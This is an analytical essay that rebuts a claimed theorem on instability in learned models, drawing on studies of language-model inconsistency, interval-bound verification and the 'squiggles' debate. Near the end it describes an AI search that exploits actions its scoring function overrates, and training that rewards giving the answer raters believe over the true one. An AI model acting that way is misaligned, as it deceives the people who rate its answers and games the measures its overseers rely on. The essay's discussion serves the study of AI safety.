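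A more modest approach justifies the preference separately for each domain. Philosophers have proposed this as a reply to Hume. According to Elliott Sober, Hume noticed that every inference from observed to unobserved cases needs some assumption, and wrongly concluded that they all need the same one. John Norton's "material theory of induction" likewise bases each inference on facts about its subject. For example, we can infer the melting point of all pure gold from one careful measurement because samples of a chemical element are alike in this respect, but we can't do the same for wax from one candle because wax comes in different mixtures.

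This approach agrees best with the evidence about learned models. Batterman and Woodward identify statistical regularities in photographs that networks may exploit, and Teney and colleagues found that the activation functions that suit photographs don't suit some tabular datasets. Sterkenburg and Grünwald apply the same idea to learning methods. Many methods take both data and a set of assumptions as input, and a theorem can show that such a method makes good use of whatever assumptions it is given.

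The local approach has two drawbacks. Each assumption needs support from further observations, which rest on further assumptions, so the justification is never quite complete. The approach also gives no general reason to expect the next task to have a simple solution, so someone has to examine that task.

### Whether past success is a circular argument

The most natural defence of simplicity, that it has worked in so many domains, is circular, because expecting it to keep working relies on the kind of inference that needs justifying. In 1954 the philosopher Nelson Goodman sharpened this problem by inventing the colour word "grue". A thing is grue if someone first observes it before 2030 and it is green, or if nobody observes it before 2030 and it is blue. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue. The observations therefore fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally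 well, but the two statements imply different colours for emeralds first seen from 2030 onwards.

Whether "grue" is more complicated than "green" depends on the language, just as description length does. Most people would reject "grue" as more complicated because its English definition mentions a date. But if a language had "grue" and "bleen" (blue if first observed before 2030 and green otherwise) as basic words, its speakers would have to define "green" as "grue if first observed before 2030 and bleen otherwise", which makes "green" the more complicated word.

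The past success of simple functions fits the claim that learners with a simplicity bias do well, but it also fits the grue-like claim that they do well only on tasks people first try before 2030. Wolpert gives a similar example with two professors who design algorithms, Smith and Jones. Smith's algorithms have beaten Jones's on most problems so far. One observer expects this to continue, while another expects whoever has mostly lost to start winning. Over all possible worlds, the second observer is right as often as the first. The second observer can even defend this rule by applying it to itself, since it has mostly failed so far and should therefore start to succeed.

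Appealing to past success is therefore circular as an answer to someone who doubts all inference from experience. But that doubt would undermine every empirical claim about learned models, including the claim that the next network will have adversarial examples because earlier ones did. Anyone who accepts ordinary tests can treat past success as evidence, because the preference for simple functions could have failed those tests, as it did on some tabular datasets.

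### The same demand on the opposing claim

"Useful functions are complex" is also an assumption about the world, so Yao has to justify it too. Almost all functions are complex, but this supports the assumption only if we count every function equally, as the no-free-lunch theorems do. If every function were equally likely to be the target, no model that learns from examples would be useful. Some learned models are useful, which is evidence that their targets are not typical functions.

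This allows for targets that are fairly complex but not random, such as the names of thousands of species. Yao could argue that most useful tasks are like that. But the description length of such a task also depends on the language used to describe it, so "complex" needs as much explanation as "simple".

The two claims also differ in how to establish them. A short program that produces a labelling shows that the labelling is simple, but, as Goldblum and colleagues note, no one can verify that a particular string has a large description length. Someone who thinks a task is complex can only point to repeated failures to find a short program for it.

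## Instability in current language models and what it means for safety

Most measurements of instability come from image classifiers, but the AI systems people use most are language models. A language model gives each possible next word a probability and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. A small change to the question can also change the probabilities. Yao's claim is only about this sensitivity to the input. A model that answered every yes-or-no question with a coin toss would be useless, but it would be a perfectly smooth function because its probabilities would never change.

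### Repeated questions and close variants

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured both random variation and sensitivity to the input, using questions that most people find easy. One asks how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers wrote three close variants of each of 136 questions and gave all 544 versions to 18 models, six times each. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. The researchers calculated that these models would be right on all of 16 tries, four at each version of a question, 86% of the time on average.

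| Model | Right on a single try | Mixed results in four tries at one version | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 0.4% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 2.6% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 2.3% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 3.1% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 3.2% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 3.8% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 31.0% | 18.6% |

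The "mixed results" column is the chance that a model gets some but not all of four tries right. For GPT-6.2 Astra this is only 0.4%, so its remaining errors are almost all repeatable. If it had made the same number of errors at random, it would have been right on all 16 tries only about 70% of the time. Averaged over all the models, about half of the shortfall on the 16-try measure comes from versions that a model always got wrong, and half from variation between runs.

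Models usually fail on only one version of a question. Each of the 12 best models failed on exactly one version in 61% to 85% of the questions where it failed at all. In one spatial puzzle, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. They failed 78 of 108 tries on that variant, but only 11 tries on the other three versions combined. A small edit can therefore turn a right answer into a wrong one. But the edit may also change the correct answer, and when models from rival companies all fail on the same variant, it is probably harder for all of them for some common reason.

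The researchers kept only questions and variants that at least one of a few earlier models had failed, so these rates don't describe everyday use. People working without tools got 90.8% of the original questions right, which is below the best models' single-try scores. Nobody tested people on the variants or on repeated tries.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and more reasoning helped much less on vision tasks than on others. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its 16-try score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks.

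### Errors that differ from run to run

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models make the same mistakes every time. They collected at least 30 answers to most questions and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance measures how widely individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. In coding tasks, the researchers recorded which tests the model's code passed. If the code passes a test seven times in ten, the average squared error is 0.3, with 0.09 from bias and 0.21 from variance, so the incoherence is 0.7. If the code always fails, the error is 1 and the incoherence is zero. A model can therefore be more incoherent than another but make fewer errors.

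The study covered models from the summer of 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini. The longer they reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. This might be because hard questions take longer, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter answers to the same question. The longer ones were more incoherent, though about equally accurate. But giving a model a larger reasoning budget made its errors slightly more coherent. This fits Kelly and colleagues' data, in which GPT-6.2 Astra gave mixed results 7.2% of the time at low effort and 0.4% at the highest.

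The multiple-choice results don't cleanly isolate randomness, because each sample also had different worked examples in its prompt. Some of the variance may come from sensitivity to the input. The coding results don't have this problem, and they also show incoherence rising with the number of actions.

In a summary of the work, Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry. They acknowledge that their method needs a known correct answer, which limits what it can show about hidden goals.

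### Changes of wording

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites an older study in which accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats that had the same meaning and differed only in details like separators, capital letters and spacing. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that rigid scoring exaggerates these effects. A program that looks for an exact pattern can mark a correct answer as wrong because the model phrased it differently. Judging answers by their meaning avoids this.

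*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions of well-known benchmarks without changing their correct answers, using changes such as typos, extra spaces, added quotation marks and paraphrases. Averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most harmful word-level change, such as typos or missing short words, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by about 6.5 points and GPT-5's by about 9.3. For paraphrases, the drops were 0.4 and 5.7 points. Because each figure is for the worst change in a group, it overstates the effect of a typical one. GPT-5 was also running with minimal reasoning.

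The researchers then measured how much of the variation in the correctness of answers came from changes to the prompt. The share was more than a quarter for the two commercial models and about half for most of the open ones. They ran each prompt only once, so these shares include random variation between runs and are upper limits on the effect of wording. Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step made it more accurate but hardly more robust. The average loss from typos, deleted short words and extra spaces fell only from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

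Some of this sensitivity is plainly a fault in the models. *On the Brittleness of LLMs* (2025) asks models whether an item, such as "North", belongs to a list of compass points. Reordering the list sometimes changed their answers, even though it can't change the correct one. On other questions, models are more consistent than people. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reports that on a test of values, people gave the same answer to paraphrases of a question about 85% of the time, while eight of nine models did so every time.

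A language model can be sensitive to wording without having singularities. A smooth function with a steep slope or a small margin is enough, as with Goodfellow and colleagues' weighted sums. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) explains this sensitivity with a Taylor expansion, which approximates the change in a function from its slope and works best for smooth functions.

### Boundaries that language models draw

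A language model can also act as a classifier if the prompt contains labelled examples followed by a new case. Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024), in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, used this to draw the models' decision boundaries. They gave each model up to 256 examples, each a pair of numbers with one of two labels, then asked it to label every point on a 50-by-50 grid.

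Even in a task where a straight line could separate the classes, the models produced fragmented regions, with islands of one label inside the other. Larger models and longer lists of examples improved accuracy but didn't reliably make the boundaries smoother. Shuffling the same examples or renaming the labels moved the boundary. For the open models, the researchers took the most probable label instead of drawing one at random, so sampling can't explain those models' islands.

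The models' irregular boundaries aren't due to the task, since standard methods found a smooth boundary from the same data. The researchers also trained one of the models further on 1,000 small classification tasks, and its boundaries on new tasks became smoother. The models' original training is an example of training that misses a stable solution.

Two years later, *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (Garnelo and Czarnecki, 2026) reported much more regular boundaries. Garnelo and Czarnecki gave Claude Opus 4.6 sixty labelled points in each of 20 two-dimensional tasks. Its answers matched those of a Gaussian process, a standard method that predicts from nearby examples, on 91.6% of grid points. Most disagreements were near the boundaries. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because the later one took a majority vote over repeated answers, which removes some random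 variation.

The language model's accuracy fell steeply when two-dimensional data were spread over as many as 64 columns, each a mixture of the original two. The extra columns added no information and left the target function as simple as before, and the accuracy of the standard methods stayed level or improved, so the failure was due to the model. It could still find and copy a column that contained the answer, even among 60 others, so it could read the table but not combine its columns. On the wider real-world tables, no standard method agreed with more than 64.8% of the model's answers.

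Studies like these cover small artificial tasks. *Decision Potential Surface* (2025) notes that mapping the boundaries of a model that writes free text is computationally much harder. Nobody has a comparable map of where small edits change a model's answers to the questions people ask in practice.

### A jump in output and a harm in the world

Yao uses "catastrophe" in a mathematical sense, for a large change in output after a small change in input, but then draws conclusions about catastrophe in the ordinary sense of disaster. A change can meet the mathematical definition without being harmful. For example, a smoke alarm works better because it jumps from silent to loud when smoke passes a certain level.

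A smooth function can be dangerous at every input. Suppose a program recommends a drug dose in proportion to body weight, but a misplaced decimal point makes every dose ten times too high. A small change in weight still produces only a small change in dose, so the program would pass any test of stability, but the overdoses could kill many patients.

Language models also fail by changing their answers too little when a question changes. In about 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues examined, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, overlooking the detail that made the question different. Reducing such a model's sensitivity to its input would make this failure more common.

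The harm to expect from a model *f* is

expected harm = Σ P(x) × cost of answering f(x) to input x

where P(x) is the probability of meeting input x. The slope of f doesn't appear in this sum, but instability matters indirectly. An adversary can choose inputs with costly answers, which changes P, and in an unstable model those inputs may lie very close to harmless ones. Instability also makes testing less informative, because a good answer to one question is weaker evidence about its neighbours.

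### Whether a verifier inherits the instability

Yao derives several corollaries about safety research from the main theorem. One is that no universal approximator can guarantee the safety of another. Yao argues that a verifier has to reason about arbitrarily complex functions, so it must also be a universal approximator and therefore have catastrophes of its own. Yao concludes that automated safety verification is impossible.

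A method called interval bounds is a counterexample, and it needs only arithmetic. Consider a small ReLU network with two inputs:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

score = h₁ − h₂

The label is "yes" if the score is positive. For the input (1, 0.5) the score is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. Suppose an adversary can change each number by up to 0.1, so x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6. Then h₁ lies between 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 and 1.1 + 0.6 = 1.7, and h₂ lies between 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7. The score therefore lies between 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6 and 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4. It is always positive, so none of the infinitely many permitted changes can flip the label.

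The true range of the score is narrower, from 0.8 to 1.2. The method overestimates the range because it ignores that h₁ and h₂ depend on the same inputs. As a result, it can certify this label only for changes smaller than 0.25, although flipping the label takes a change of at least 0.5. Between those sizes it returns "not proven". If the computer rounds every bound outwards, the method never certifies a label that a permitted change could flip, whatever the size of the ReLU network.

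The verifier's output jumps from "certified" to "not proven" when the permitted change reaches 0.25. This jump is a catastrophe in the mathematical sense, but its only effect is that the verifier gives no guarantee.

Yao's argument fails because it assumes that a verifier must give the right verdict on every possible network. Yao also mentions Rice's theorem, by which no program can correctly answer a non-trivial question about behaviour for every program. But a verifier may leave many cases undecided, and neither argument rules out a proof about one particular network.

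A reliable checker can certify the work of an unreliable system. Kelly and colleagues include among recent advances in AI the proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released in November 2026. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The checker doesn't have to be able to find the proof, and its result doesn't depend on the stability of the system that found it.

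Another corollary, on systems that modify themselves to become safer, conflicts with Yao's own definitions. Yao adds the catastrophe density of the system to that of its modification process and concludes that the total is at least twice the original. But catastrophe density is a share of the input space, and Yao argues that it is close to one for large networks, so doubling it would give more than the whole space.

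### What such guarantees leave out

The certificate for the small network shows that its label is stable near one input, but not that the label is right. If "yes" is the wrong answer at (1, 0.5), the method has certified a stable error. The certificate also covers only changes of the stated kind and size. For a photograph, a certificate for limited changes to each pixel doesn't cover a rotation or a different camera. For text, someone would have to list the permitted edits, and no such list covers every way of asking the same question.

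Interval bounds also widen from layer to layer, so they usually prove nothing about a large network that has had no special training. Even with networks built for certification, many photographs have no guarantee.

The hardest part is stating what to prove. Zack M. Davis points out in his 2024 essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* that a machine can't check whether an image is an adversarial example, because that depends on how it looks to people. Interval bounds avoid this problem by assuming that the correct label is the same throughout a small region. The claim "The model never gives harmful advice" has no comparable region to check, because harm depends on who follows the advice and what happens next.

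Asking the model how it decides can't replace a proof. Garnelo and Czarnecki asked Claude Opus 4.6 to state the rule behind its predictions in their 20 two-dimensional tasks. The predictions and the stated rule both matched the pattern in the data in only six tasks. In four others, the predictions mostly matched but the stated rule didn't.

### Yao's trilemma

Developers aren't forced to choose among the three options in Yao's conclusion, because the first rests on a complexity limit that isn't valid. Those options are to keep models too simple to be useful, to accept failures almost everywhere, or to give up this kind of guarantee and find new ways to operate uncontrollable systems safely.

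Networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 are a fourth option. Their scores never change by more than the input does, whatever the size of the network, so they meet Yao's condition for a safe score at every input. Current versions are less accurate than ordinary networks, which is a real drawback but doesn't show that safe scores are impossible.

A developer can also guarantee something about a system without analysing the network at all. Suppose a model recommends doses for a drug pump, and a separate program delivers

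dose = the smaller of the recommendation and 2 units

The patient then never gets more than 2 units at a time, even if the model is as erratic as Yao fears. The cap doesn't prevent a dose that is too low, so the designer has to handle that separately. The cap works because someone could say in advance which outputs would be dangerous.

Yao says that accepting failures makes safety "statistical rather than provable", but statistical evidence can still be strong. If a model makes no dangerous errors in 10,000 tests chosen at random from its normal inputs, its rate of such errors is below 0.03% with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to inputs from the same source, not to those an adversary picks. Yao rightly warns that random tests can miss rare failures, but gives the density of failures as the reason. Density does not support the warning, because if almost every input were a failure,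 the first few tests would find one.

The advice to design systems on the assumption that a model will sometimes fail is sound even without the theorems, because Kelly and colleagues found that even the best model did not answer easy questions consistently.

### Strange functions and unintended ones

Davis's essay discusses a related worry, that training produces functions with odd exceptions no one would expect. In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of mainstream AI development, predicted "weird squiggles" in learned functions. He meant that the functions would mislabel some inputs that look typical, and that more computing power would not fix this. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that classifying every altered picture correctly probably takes a larger network and more data than classifying most natural ones, but that adversarial training would probably work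 if both were provided.

Davis cautiously favours Christiano's view. One reason is an experiment in which Aleksander Madry and colleagues trained a network on adversarial examples of handwritten digits. Attacks on this network succeeded only by making visible changes, such as deleting part of the loop of a 9 to turn it into a 4 or a 7. Another reason is that attacks on robust networks can also change what people see. But handwritten digits are an easy case, and robust accuracy on photographs is still far below human levels.

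Davis adds a warning that applies even to a very accurate function. Suppose an AI system scores actions with a function that is right about nearly all ordinary ones, then searches an enormous number of unusual actions for the highest score. The search has the same effect as an adversary because it tends to find actions that the function overrates.

Davis has also criticised an illustration tied to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In the illustration, one shape stands for the training data and another for the trained model. The model's shape has to fit the data but is unconstrained elsewhere, so a great many complicated shapes would fit equally well. Davis objects that this treats all the shapes as equally likely. Training favours simple functions, so counting the complicated alternatives is a poor guide to which function it will produce. Yao's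 argument from typical functions has the same flaw.

Davis also cites Felix Draxler and colleagues, who found in 2018 that paths of consistently low error connect the networks from separate training runs. This suggests that training is more predictable than the illustration implies, but low error on ordinary data doesn't guarantee the same behaviour on unusual inputs. Crawford and colleagues' bugs fool one network but not others trained in the same way, so separate training runs do produce some differences in behaviour.

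Davis's respondents argue that a preference for simple functions doesn't solve the problem, because many simple functions can fit the same data. The function that training finds may follow a regularity that people haven't noticed, so it may look strange to them. Davis doesn't claim that making AI systems safe is easy, and accepts that a more careful version of the counting argument might succeed.

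The respondents are right that simplicity doesn't distinguish the intended function from others. Suppose developers train a model on answers that people have rated. "Give the true answer" and "give the answer the rater believes" are both short rules, and they agree whenever the rater is right. When the rater is wrong, the second rule gets better ratings, though the developers intended the first. In Marty and colleagues' digit experiments, classifying by colour and classifying by shape were two such rules.

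Davis's point still matters for what developers should do. Choosing the data carefully would help little if training produced arbitrary complicated functions. But if training reliably finds simple ones, developers can change which rule the model learns by adding examples on which the intended rule and the alternatives disagree. For the rated answers, those examples are questions the raters get wrong, labeled correctly by someone who knows the answer. Such labels are hard to get when no person knows the answer.
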